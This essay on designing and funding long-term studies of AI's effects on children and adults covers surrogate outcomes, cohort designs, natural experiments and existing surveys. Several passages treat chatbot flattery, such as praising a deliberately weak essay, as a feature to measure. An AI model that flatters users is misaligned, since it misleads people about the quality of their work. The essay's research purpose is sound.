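Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but one that acts early may entrench ineffective rules. The report does not settle how long governments have. It says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030 (quoted by the law firm Wiggin).

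A legislature can choose the option that looks best today and change it when a decade-long study's results arrive. In the example, on current evidence, restricting AI companions is worth $90 million a year more than allowing them. At a closing rate of 5%, a legislature that allowed them until the ten-year study's results arrived would expect to lose about $690 million. If it restricts companions now and revises the law later, it avoids that loss and can still benefit from the study's information, as long as researchers can recruit in states without a restriction. That information is worth about $1,230 million in total, so waiting would be better only if passing the law created more than a 56% chance that nobody could change it afterwards.

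Waiting can also be hard to reverse if millions of teenagers become attached to AI companions in the meantime. So when two options look about equally good, a legislature should prefer the one that is easier to reverse. For AI companions, that is probably a restriction, although a company that shuts down because of it may not reopen.

A promise to look at the evidence later is weak unless the law sets a date and requires a response. To use a ten-year study, Virginia would need a review in about year 11 as well as the one-year review its technology commission recommended. A sunset clause is stronger because it ends the law automatically unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses keep *k* low, but they can also let a useful protection lapse because legislators are busy or an industry lobbies them to do nothing. A compulsory vote after each wave of results would avoid that problem if the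 law stayed in force until the vote.

Some critics argue that calls for more research mainly serve to delay regulation. Tobacco companies set a strong precedent when they responded to early evidence on smoking by promising to fund research while fighting regulation. The SAFE BOTs Act could raise a similar suspicion because it combines a four-year study with a block on state rules. Even when a cohort study is fully independent, a company could argue that governments should wait for its results.

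Long studies can delay action when someone offers a study as a substitute for a decision, but governments would not necessarily act sooner without them. Doll and Hill's work gave people who wanted restrictions on smoking their best evidence, and Australia's parliament did not wait for researchers. A funder can reduce the risk of delay by stating in the decision record what the decision-maker should do before the results arrive. Publishing that statement with the grant announcement makes it harder for a company to cite the study as a reason to wait. If the study's supporters will not back any interim rule, even one with a review date, the funder should ask what evidence would ever persuade them.

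## Deciding what to collect now and what can wait

Even if AI soon does most research, funders have reason to start long studies now, because AI can speed up only some parts of them. Suppose a study takes one year to design, follows children for ten years and takes two years to analyse. If AI made the design and analysis 900 times faster, they would take little more than a day in total, but the children would still need ten years to grow up. A funder who waited until 2031 for such AI would have results in 2041, while one who began measuring children in 2027 could use the same AI for the analysis and have results in 2037.

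The figure of 900 comes from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. It concluded that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably still hold back progress. Companies can ease that shortage by buying more computers, but a study that follows children has to wait for them to grow up.

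In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei includes the "speed of the outside world" and the "need for data" among the limits on even very intelligent AI. Experiments on people often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought agrees that some experiments must happen one after another and that human drug trials are hard to speed up. It still expects a century of technological progress in a decade, because fields such as mathematics can advance without waiting for medicine.

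Forethought also considers which work people should leave to AI. Searching for new drugs now has little lasting value if AI will soon do it far faster, but work with long time lags has to start early. The forum post *Which questions can’t we punt?* applies a similar test to AI strategy and recommends postponing any question that a much larger, AI-assisted research effort could answer in time. It gives a rough guess that capacity for strategy research will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

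### What cannot wait

For each part of a study, a funder can ask whether a researcher in 2036, with unlimited help from AI, could still produce it.

| Part of the study | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline tests of mood and unaided ability | Now, before heavy use | Nobody can test a child as she was before she used AI |
| Recruiting people who use AI little or not at all | Now | There are fewer of them each year |
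| Consent for later contact and for linking school, health and tax records | Now | People move away, and those whom researchers can still find will differ from the rest |
| Logs of AI use | Now | Companies and users delete them, and memory is a poor substitute |
| Records of which model people used | Now | Companies update models and retire old ones |
| Most statistical analysis | Later | The data will keep, and methods will improve |
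| Sorting interviews by theme | Later | Recordings will keep, and AI can sort them quickly |
| Theories that explain the results | Mostly later | The results do not exist yet |

A recent survey shows why the baseline matters. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found worse mental health among students who turned to AI when distressed. JED's head of research said the data could not show whether AI had contributed or whether distressed students were more likely to turn to it. Measuring the same students before they first used a chatbot would have shown how distressed they already were.

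An average for similar people cannot replace a person's missing baseline. *The challenges of implementing hybrid baselines* (2026) argues that group averages are unsuitable as baselines for individuals. If the average child scores 100, a girl who scores 95 at fourteen may have fallen from 110 or risen from 80.

Records of models matter because, as Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, an update can alter a chatbot between one measurement and the next. Two children who report using "the same" chatbot for an hour a day, one in 2026 and the other in 2028, may have had very different experiences. A log of dates and model versions would let researchers tell those experiences apart. Researchers could also send the same few hundred requests to each popular chatbot every month and store the answers, which would show, for example, when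 a tutor began giving hints instead of solutions.

It is already fairly realistic to leave analysis for later. Bann (2025) showed researchers how AI agents can review literature, find data and analyse them. Teams still have to do some analysis early, because if they don't check the first wave of data, they will repeat any faulty questions in the second. *Which questions can’t we punt?* recommends a small early effort even on questions that people postpone, in case they have misjudged what can wait. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a piece of analysis well and in time, paying people to do it now has about half the value it would otherwise have.

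It is harder to decide whether theoretical work can wait. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* reports a view that research done by "just thinking about it" is the hardest to automate. Researchers also need some theory now to decide what to measure. For example, they need a questionnaire if "dependence" means distress when a chatbot is unavailable, but a test if it means being unable to do a task alone.

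### How fast comparison groups are disappearing

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes an October survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used AI chatbots. Bellwether's figures for children of similar ages were much lower, probably because Bellwether counted only apps on the children's devices.

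At those rates, if a study recruited 1,000 nine-year-olds today, 640 of them would never have used a chatbot. By the time they were thirteen, about 270 would still be non-users, and probably fewer, since use is rising. The other 370 would be very useful to researchers, who would have measured each of them before and after they started. A study that began four years later with thirteen-year-olds would have no measurements from before such children started.

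Teenagers' use of AI is also changing rapidly from year to year. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in autumn 2025. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time. The surveys used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that non-users fell from 36% of teenagers to 23%. If their share keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year, it will be 6% in 2029. A study that recruited teenagers at random would then need about three times as many participants as it would today to compare users and non-users with the same precision.

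Even these figures may be too low. The JED survey found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, compared with 65% of the same age group in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey. The institute counted only use in free time, which leaves out children who use AI only for school.

Researchers have more time to recruit adults. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and a quarter used them almost daily. But adults who don't use AI differ from those who do. In survey data that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education also predicts health, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could make AI look beneficial even if it has no effect.

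Non-users will probably become less typical as they become rarer. Almost no teenagers used a chatbot in 2021, but a teenager who doesn't use one in 2031 may have parents who ban AI, or may not have a reliable internet connection. A study can recruit extra non-users to get a large enough sample, but they would still be unusual in these ways.

Differences in how much teenagers use AI should last longer than the difference between users and non-users. Only 47% of teenagers in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey used AI at least weekly. About half of teenagers who use chatbots do so daily, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026). Researchers will therefore be able to compare heavy and light users for some years after teenagers who have never used AI become hard to find. They should recruit now for studies comparing users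 with non-users, and have slightly more time to recruit for studies of heavy use.

### People who are exposed without using AI

Parikh and colleagues point out that people who don't use AI can still be exposed to it. An AI system may assess their insurance claims, choose the posts they see or decide how long they wait in an emergency department. Parikh and colleagues call this "ambient" exposure, a term they borrow from research on air pollution, and they call a person's own deliberate use of AI "personal" exposure.

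People who don't use AI can still be exposed to it through others. A pupil who avoids chatbots may have a teacher who plans lessons with one and friends who ask one for advice instead of her. In a hypothetical example, a school stops setting essays because of AI, and every pupil's writing score falls by three points. Pupils who use chatbots lose another four. Comparing users with non-users in that school would reveal only four of the seven points that users lost. Researchers would need to compare the school with similar schools that kept setting essays to find the other three.

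A study therefore needs some participants from places where AI has arrived late and some who don't use it. AIR plans to include communities with very different levels of access to technology in its AI Century Study. That will help, though communities with little access are often poor, and income affects children in many other ways. Differences that arise by accident are more informative, such as when one of two similar school districts gets its AI system two years late because of a contract dispute. Parikh and colleagues suggest that researchers also use changes in law or in a platform's safety filters in this way. To do so in 2036, researchers will need to know exactly when each change happened and whom it affected, which is easy to record now.

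Companies' logs cannot replace such a study because they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Logs are much more useful when cohort members agree to have them linked to their test results.

### Do social data resemble biological data?

The most prominent funder to act on a similar argument did so in biology. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the maker of ChatGPT, announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific data. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain that AI has begun to contribute new knowledge in parts of mathematics, where people can verify a breakthrough without collecting data. For disease, they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to require new observations as well as intelligence.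 They add that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

Much of this applies to AI's effects on people. No AI system, however clever, can deduce from today's data how well children with AI tutors will write at nineteen. The foundation also prefers "direct" data. One of its grants pays to measure the targets on the surface of tumour cells, which researchers usually have to predict from genetic sequences. Similarly, asking a teenager whether her writing has improved is a poor substitute for having her write an essay without AI.

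A biologist can usually measure a protein in 2036 that nobody measured in 2026, because it will still fold in the same way. But children who are nine in 2026 will be nineteen by then, and researchers will no longer be able to observe how AI affected them at nine. Social data is therefore more urgent to collect, but it also goes out of date faster, since findings about one generation of chatbots may not apply to the next.

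A bigger difference is that cause is harder to establish in social data. Mahajan and Trefethen give the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that learned from a public database to predict the shapes of proteins and proved its accuracy in an open competition. Scientists could check its predictions against shapes they had measured, but they have no equivalent list of correct answers for whether a chatbot made someone lonely. Data on a million more people who chose their own chatbots would still leave doubt about whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Size alone is therefore a poor reason to fund a social dataset, which becomes much more valuable if it includes some random or accidental variation in people's exposure to AI.

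### Reasons to collect less

Researchers who collect data without a question in mind may collect the wrong data. A study designed in 2021 might have recorded every child's screen time but nothing about chatbots. A writer at Wellcome, a health research charity, wondered whether a perfect dataset for depression would look the same as one for psychosis. The decision records described earlier reduce this risk, but nobody can list every future question.

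It helps to keep raw material. If a study stores a child's essay as well as the mark, a researcher in 2036 can have AI assess the essay for originality, vocabulary or something nobody has thought of yet. Mitchell and colleagues describe early attempts to have models estimate psychological traits from people's writing, but warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations. Giving some participants a standard questionnaire when their writing is collected would let later researchers check the AI's estimates against the answers.

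A more fundamental objection is that future AI may not need new data. Forethought expects AI researchers to get more out of existing data, and Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of today's limits. An AI system could search millions of school records for accidents like the delayed contract and estimate effects that no human team had time to look for. This is a good reason not to fund a cohort study that would collect only exam results. But better analysis cannot recover what nobody recorded in any form, and school records rarely show whether a pupil had help from AI or has anyone to talk to.

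Researchers could avoid the wait by using simulations. Forethought suggests that high-quality simulations could often replace experiments, even in the social sciences, and Mitchell and colleagues list simulated users among three established ways to study long-term contact with AI. In principle, researchers could simulate a childhood in an afternoon and randomly assign any chatbot to it without harming anyone. They could compare a hundred tutor designs before testing the best two on real pupils.

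It is hard to know whether simulated people change as real ones do. Suppose a simulation overstates the growth of dependence by 0.005 standard deviations a month. Over ten years the error would reach 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the effects researchers expect to find. To detect the monthly error in a one-month trial, they would need about 640,000 people in each group. Short trials therefore cannot show that a simulation is accurate over a decade. Researchers would have to compare it with real people followed for that long, so better simulation would make having at least one good cohort more valuable. Trials can directly check simulations of effects that appear within weeks, and simulation may soon replace some of those trials.

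Privacy is the strongest reason to limit what a study stores. Conversations with chatbots can include confessions, medical worries and details about people who never agreed to take part. Removing names may offer less protection each year, as AI gets better at identifying people from their writing. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 40% of parents of teenage chatbot users named uncertainty about where the information goes as a drawback, compared with only 27% of the teenagers.

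Mitchell and colleagues also warn that long controlled studies include only people willing to take part, which biases the results. Asking for personal data could make that bias worse. Parents who worry about data may also restrict AI at home, so requiring their children's logs could drive away the lightly exposed children the study needs most. Researchers can ask for logs separately and let families who refuse still join. For most participants, software on the phone could record only the model, the time spent and the type of request, and the study could keep full conversations from a smaller group who agree to it. The study would then have less raw material for answering unforeseen questions. A parent's consent for a nine-year-old should not bind the child for life, so the study should ask for the child's own consent at eighteen and delete the conversations if she refuses.

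## Getting usable results in the first years

If researchers in the AI companion example could report in year three instead of year ten, an equally accurate answer would be worth 3.4 times as much at Patel's closing rate of 16%. Before costs, the early answer would still be the better choice if its accuracy fell from 80%, as long as it stayed above about 65%. At Erdil's rate of 5%, it would have to stay above about 74%. Several designs save time this way, but each gives up some certainty.

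### Overlapping age cohorts

Researchers can cover most of childhood in three years by following several age groups at once.

| Age in 2027 | Age in 2030 | Year of birth | Age at ChatGPT's release in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 2021 | 1 |
| 9 | 12 | 2018 | 4 |
| 12 | 15 | 2015 | 7 |
| 15 | 18 | 2012 | 10 |

Together the four groups span ages 6 to 18 by 2030. A single cohort that started at six would take until 2039.

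The combined picture is accurate only if today's six-year-olds will develop between 15 and 18 much as today's fifteen-year-olds do. Cáncer, Estrada and Ferrer (2023), in *A Dynamic Approach to Control for Cohort Differences in Maturation Speed*, warn that technological change can break this assumption and bias the results substantially. AI may well break it, because the oldest group learned to read and write before ChatGPT existed, while the youngest will not remember a time without it.

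In 2030 researchers can partly check whether the groups' results form a single age trend by comparing the youngest group, who will then be nine, with the children who were nine in 2027. A large gap would show that they do not, but a small one would support combining the results only at age nine. Shlomo, Skinner and Kim (2019), in *Theoretical Sampling Design Options for a New Birth Cohort*, found no agreement on how many ages neighbouring groups should share. Some statisticians consider one or two too few, and others want at least five or six. With yearly tests, neighbouring groups in the table share one age, and they would need seven years to share five.

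Splitting the sample also reduces precision. If 4,000 children take part, only 1,000 of them provide data on how children change between ages 9 and 12, which doubles the margin of error compared with a single cohort of 4,000. In simulations by Shlomo and colleagues, models that fitted one growth curve to all the ages lost little precision, but researchers had to allow for differences between the groups.

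The biggest loss is that no child is observed at both 6 and 18, so the study could not show whether the children who relied on chatbots at 6 are the ones who struggle at 18. That question is often the reason for wanting a decade-long study.

Attrition should be lower, because families have to take part for only three years. The Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born in 2000 and 2001, still had 61% of its original sample when they were 14. An Indian study of about 10,000 people aged 6 to 23, described in *Consortium on Vulnerability to Externalizing Disorders and Addictions (cVEDA)*, saves money by randomly assigning each participant to a follow-up after either one year or two. A funder could also start all four groups together, publish provisional results in 2030 and then keep following the youngest, so that observations of that group gradually replace the data borrowed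 from the older ones.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. For example, cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such measurements into one prediction.

1. Researchers find older data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. The Millennium Cohort Study might do, since its members are now in their mid-twenties.
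2. They use the older data to build a formula that predicts the late outcome. Suppose each extra point in reading at 11 goes with 0.5 points more on a test of unaided reasoning at 20, and each extra point for persistence at 11 goes with 0.3 points more.
3. They take the same early measurements in the new study. Suppose a randomised trial finds that an AI tutor lowers reading at 11 by 2 points and persistence by 5.
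4. They apply the formula. The tutor's predicted effect at 20 is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.5 points, nine years before anyone can observe it.

The surrogate index is E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average late outcome *Y* among people in the older data with early measurements *S* and background *X*. The estimated effect is the average index among people who had the AI minus the average among those who did not.

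The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the AI affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. If two children have the same background and the same scores at 11, having had the tutor must make no further difference to the late outcome. The method also assumes comparability, meaning that the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in the older data and in the new study.

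Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from three other sites. With six quarters of data, the index predicted that the programme would raise average employment over nine years by 6.1 percentage points, and the actual effect was 6.4. If they had assumed that the effect in the first six quarters would last, they would have predicted 11.7.

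This success depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The older data also came from the same state and the same years as the trial, and such a match is impossible for a new exposure like AI.

Surrogacy could fail for AI because people go on using it. If the child in the example keeps her tutor until 18 and loses another 3 points from the later use, the true effect is −5.5, not −2.5. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of online platforms, where a permanent change to a product keeps affecting users after the experiment ends. AI may also affect people in ways the older studies never measured, such as attachment to a chatbot.

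Comparability is just as doubtful, because the formula came from children who had to persist with hard problems without an AI to solve them. If persistence at 11 matters less to children who grow up with AI, so that each point is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, the predicted effect shrinks to −1.5.

Tests of the method elsewhere found errors in both directions. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied it to nine trials in poorer countries that had lasted 5 to 20 years. On average, the method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, half the size of the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks without AI. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes the opposite error. If schools in the older data gave good readers extra opportunities later, the method counts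 the benefits of those opportunities as effects of early reading and predicts too large an effect.

Companies use similar methods to decide which product changes to keep. At Netflix, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 tests. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the longer results supported. Both can be true if most changes had no clear effect. In Sigerson and colleagues' paper, experts from 15 platforms and four universities warn that a formula learned from one kind of change can give misleading predictions about another, and that it goes out of date.

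While a longitudinal study is still running, researchers could test their predictions by using the first wave to predict the third-year results, publishing the prediction and checking how far off it was. They would have good reason to stop relying on the formula behind the prediction if it failed. An accurate prediction would make the formula more credible, but the formula could still miss effects that take ten years to develop.

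### Early waves with thresholds for action

A funder can schedule waves of data collection in years one, two and three, and publish in advance which results would trigger which actions. For example, an education ministry might commit to stop buying an AI tutor for under-14s if, after two years, pupils who have it score at least 0.2 standard deviations lower on unaided tests than pupils who don't. This turns the decision record's "result that would change it" into a commitment with a date, and makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result after seeing it.

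Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of five waves, the chance of at least one can reach 23%. Accepting only a 1% chance at each wave keeps the total below 5%, but the study then needs about 50% more participants to be equally likely to detect a real effect.

Early effects can also fade or reverse. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, note that excitement about a new tool can distort results until people settle into using it. Facebook once removed some of its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues report that such reversals are rare, though more common when the quality of content changes.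 A chatbot that flatters people could plausibly please them at first and put them off later.

When an early result crosses a threshold, a government should respond with steps it can reverse, such as a pause in purchasing. It should not sign a ten-year contract because of a good result in year two.

### Bans, age limits and model updates

In a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange changes exposure for some people but not for similar people. New York's ban on certain chatbot features, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a good opportunity for one. If teenagers' loneliness falls by 0.10 standard deviations in New York after the ban and by 0.04 in neighbouring states, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers need measurements from before the ban to make this comparison, so a study that starts later would have to use data from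 existing surveys.

The estimate is wrong if something else happened only in New York, such as a new mental health programme in its schools. Companies might also find it simpler to remove the features everywhere, which would leave no comparison group. The ban may slightly affect New Yorkers' friends in New Jersey, through the indirect exposure that Parikh and colleagues describe.

Age limits allow a closer comparison. New Yorkers who have just turned 18 can use the features, while those a month short of 18 cannot, and the two groups are otherwise very similar. But their exposure differs by only a few weeks, so the comparison can reveal quick effects and will miss those that build up over years.

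Model updates are the most frequent natural experiments. When a company changes its chatbot overnight, researchers can compare its users with people who use a rival product. The company could make a better comparison possible by keeping a small random group on the old settings for two years and letting independent researchers survey both groups. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year, but a typical one lasts between three days and three months. A two-year experiment would give strong evidence about one change to one product, provided that the people on the old settings did not move to a different chatbot.

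### Random encouragement and delayed access

Researchers can randomly encourage some people to use AI more or less, even though they cannot keep people away from it for ten years. Suppose they offer a random half of a group of teenagers free access to an AI tutor. In the half with the offer, 70% use the tutor, compared with 50% of the rest, and the average score is one point lower. Because the offer changed the behaviour of only 20% of the teenagers, the tutor is estimated to have lowered those teenagers' scores by 1 ÷ 0.2, or five points.

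This calculation assumes that the offer affects scores only by changing who uses the tutor, and that it discourages nobody from using it. The result applies only to teenagers who used the tutor because of the offer, and they may differ from those who would have used one anyway. The design also needs a large sample. By the inverse-square rule given earlier, a trial that would need 256 people in each group if everyone complied would need 6,400 in each here. If 90% of teenagers come to use AI tutors without encouragement and 95% with it, the trial would need more than 100,000 in each group. Encouragement trials are therefore much easier to run now than they will be in 2032.

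Delaying access for some schools makes the groups differ more in their use of an AI tutor. A government that cannot supply every school at once can choose by lottery which schools get the tutor first. If half of English schools got it in autumn 2027 and the other half in autumn 2029, researchers would have two years of fairly clean comparison. Pupils in Year 10 (aged 14 or 15) at the delayed schools in autumn 2027 would finish Year 11 before the tutor arrived, so researchers could follow them into adulthood as a comparison group.

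Pupils who don't get the tutor in the lottery could still use other chatbots at home, which would make the tutor's effect look smaller. Younger pupils in both groups would eventually get the tutor, so for them the trial can show only whether starting two years earlier makes a difference, not what happens to children who never have one.

### When the AI changes between waves

In all these designs, the AI changes during the study, which matters more the longer the study lasts. A trial of aspirin tests the same molecule throughout, but a study of chatbots that runs from 2027 to 2036 follows people through a series of different systems. If *z* is the AI a person uses in a given year, the study measures the outcome of the whole sequence, *Y*(*z*₂₀₂₇, *z*₂₀₂₈, …, *z*₂₀₃₆), and no later child will encounter the same one. Legislators in 2037 will want to know about the AI of 2037, and a result about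 the chatbots of 2026 may not hold even for those of 2030.

The people in a study also change as they learn what a chatbot is good for, customise it and find new uses for it. If a girl depends on her chatbot more at twelve than at nine, the cause may be the newer model, her three years of practice or her age.

The most useful remedy is to record what the AI does rather than which product it is. Mitchell and colleagues argue that chatbots pose greater long-term risks than earlier technologies because they remember users, adapt to them and seem human. Researchers can measure such features in ways that still make sense after the product names change.

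| Feature | What researchers could record |
|---|---|
| Memory | How many days later the chatbot still brings up a personal detail |
| Flattery | How often it praises a deliberately weak essay |
| Voice | The share of conversations in speech, and how expressive the voice sounds |
| Help with homework | How often it gives the answer before a hint |

A finding that children stop revising their work when a chatbot praises weak essays could apply to any later system that does the same. It would also be useful to legislators, because regulating a feature, as New York did with memory, is easier than keeping a list of products up to date.

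Researchers can link these measurements to people by logging which model version each person used and when. But two people using the same version can have different experiences, because a chatbot that remembers its user may flatter one and challenge the other. Researchers could, with permission, run their test questions through some participants' own accounts, although the questions might change what the chatbot remembers.

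Questionnaires have to change as well. Researchers who keep every question for ten years will end up asking about products nobody uses, but they cannot measure change if they replace them all. A reasonable compromise is to keep about three-quarters of each wave the same, including all the tests of unaided ability, and replace the rest. When researchers replace a question, they can give the old version to a random half of participants and the new one to the other half to compare the answers. Questions with no earlier version will still lack a baseline. Families cannot agree in 2027 to share data about features that do not exist yet, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting participants update their consent during a study.

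These remedies leave several problems unsolved, partly because features may interact. Suppose memory alone raises a dependence score by 2 points and flattery alone by 3, but a chatbot that remembers which flattery works raises it by 9. Researchers who had studied few chatbots with both features would add the two effects and predict 5. Features also tend to arrive together. If one update brings a better memory, a warmer voice and more accurate answers, researchers running a cohort study will struggle to tell which of them mattered. Trials that assign features separately, as Fang and colleagues did with voice, can help. But they can only test features that already exist, and researchers can't score a 2026 chatbot on a feature that a company will invent in 2031.

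Growth in AI capability is the hardest change to allow for. A tutor that gives hints today and a later one that understands pupils better than any teacher does could get the same score for "hints before answers" but have opposite effects. A funder can at least measure how quickly findings go out of date by recruiting a new group of nine-year-olds every three years. If flattery from AI has the same effect on the groups of 2027, 2030 and 2033, the finding is probably about children rather than a particular generation of AI, and will last. If the effect changes each time, older results deserve little weight. Each new group adds to the cost, and the effect could still change in a fourth group after staying the same in three.

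### Three fast trials in English schools

On 27 November 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation, an English research charity, invited secondary schools to join three randomised trials planned for spring and summer 2027.

| Who runs it | Pupils | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 maths | Google Gemini's guided mode for homework, or usual homework support | In class, after six weeks of use | Up to 51 |
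| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science | Guided AI, standard AI or no AI for revision | Without AI, one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9 biology | Learning with or without AI tools | Around three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The science trial is the most useful model for a longer study because it compares guided AI help, standard AI help and no AI. It will use either Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. If guided help beats standard help in both products, the result is more likely to apply to their successors. The Leeds team will also examine how well pupils judge when to leave a task to AI. This could become a valuable early measurement if pupils who judge well at 14 learn more by 18, which only a longer study can establish.

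Pupils should have taken the tests before the government's end-of-2027 deadline for offering AI tutors nationally, though the analysis may take longer. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effects of years of use, since six weeks of guided homework is a tiny part of a pupil's education. The trials could still give a longitudinal study an inexpensive start. It could follow pupils from up to 134 schools who have already taken a test and whose early AI use was partly determined by random assignment. The Year 10 pupils will take their national GCSE exams in 2028 and the Year 9 pupils in 2029, so linked school records could provide the next measurement at little cost.

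The foundation's announcement describes no follow-up beyond the first few weeks. A funder who wants longer follow-up should pay the trial teams to ask families, ideally when they sign up, for permission to link their records and contact them again.

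## Comparing the candidate studies

The cost of a long study depends heavily on what researchers do at each visit. The extension of the ABCD Study is one of the expensive ones. In *Limited Competition for the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development -Extended (ABCD-E) Study*, the US National Institutes of Health offers up to $223 million over five years to follow almost 12,000 people into their twenties. That is about $3,700 per person per year, and it pays for brain scans, biological samples and cognitive tests at 21 sites. Some of the money is presumably spent on keeping people in the study, which ABCD does unusually well. Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026) reports that 95% of the original 11,880 children are still taking part, whereas Britain's Millennium Cohort Study had kept 61% of its sample by age 14.

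Interviews and simple measurements cost far less. UKRI, the British government's research funder, is spending £42.8 million on Generation New Era, which aims to recruit 30,000 babies born in 2026 and collect data on them twice before they start school. That comes to about £710 per family for each round of data collection ($930 at $1.30 to the pound). If only 20,000 families join and the budget stays the same, each round will cost 50% more per family.

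At $930 a visit, measuring 10,000 children at the start and then every two years for a decade would cost about $56 million, close to the $60 million assumed in the AI companion example. Yearly visits at ABCD's price would cost about $370 million. A legislature would learn little from brain scans about whether teenagers are lonelier or write worse without help, so a funder interested in those questions can leave the scans out.

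We can roughly estimate the price of an add-on module from the share of visit time it takes. If a two-hour visit costs $930, a ten-minute module would cost about $80 per person, or just under $1 million per wave for 12,000 people. The true cost could be lower, because the existing study has already paid to recruit people and bring them in.

### Which existing studies already measure AI use

ABCD's great advantage for research on AI is that its members took their first tests at nine or ten, years before ChatGPT existed. But it has measured their AI use poorly. ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* lists the questions about screens that participants answered up to their seven-year visits. The questions cover television, games, texting, social media and video calls, but not chatbots. Software on participants' phones also recorded three weeks of use. On Android phones it logged which app was open,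 while the data released for iPhones show only typing and when the screen was on. The summaries sort apps into categories such as "social" and "productivity", so they do not distinguish chatbots from other apps in the same category, such as calendars.

A module in ABCD would also deliver data slowly. Before each yearly release, staff remove personal details, correct errors and have scientists review the data (ABCD Study, 2026). The study is in its tenth year, but the latest release covers most non-imaging measurements only up to the seven-year visits, according to the NBDC Data Hub, which distributes the data. Outside researchers might therefore wait until 2029 or later for answers that participants give in 2027. The extension also could not run a clinical trial that randomly assigns participants an AI tutor, because NIH's call excludes trials.

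Two new cohort studies are still early enough to influence. According to its launch announcement, Generation New Era will explore how technological change affects early childhood, but the announcement does not mention AI. NatCen's *Generation New Era* describes a pilot in August and September 2026, so the first questionnaire is probably almost settled, but the one for ages three to four is not due for several years. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to interview about 17,000 young people and their parents from autumn 2027 for the NLSY27, a new cohort study focused on work. The University of Kansas's *KU researcher part of national survey* reports that the study will follow its cohort for more than four decades.

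The Bureau of Labor Statistics was still developing the questionnaire when it wrote *National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 2027 Pretest*. In *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, the Foundation for American Innovation urges the bureau to add questions about AI before the first round. Adding them may be the cheapest opportunity available to any funder, since a few minutes of questions in 2027 would provide a baseline for 40 years of data on jobs and pay.

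Understanding Society is an obvious candidate for studying adults in Britain. *Understanding Society Innovation Panel Wave 16* (Vine, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) describes its Innovation Panel, which exists to test new questions and methods. The Health and Retirement Study, which regularly interviews Americans over 50, could do the same for older people. A funder should check both studies' latest questionnaires before paying for questions they may already include.

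Several surveys do ask about AI in detail, but lack the other measurements that a long study needs or don't follow the same people:

- The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Germany has invited the same group of Americans to six surveys about how they use and see AI.
- Pew Research Center (2026) put a set of AI questions to its standing American panel in February.
- FedScoop (2026) reports that the American Time Use Survey will carry AI questions for two years from January 2027. It is a repeated cross-sectional survey, with different people each year.
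- Henseke, Davies and colleagues, in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*, found that 20% of British workers used software incorporating AI in 2024. Theirs is also a repeated cross-sectional survey.

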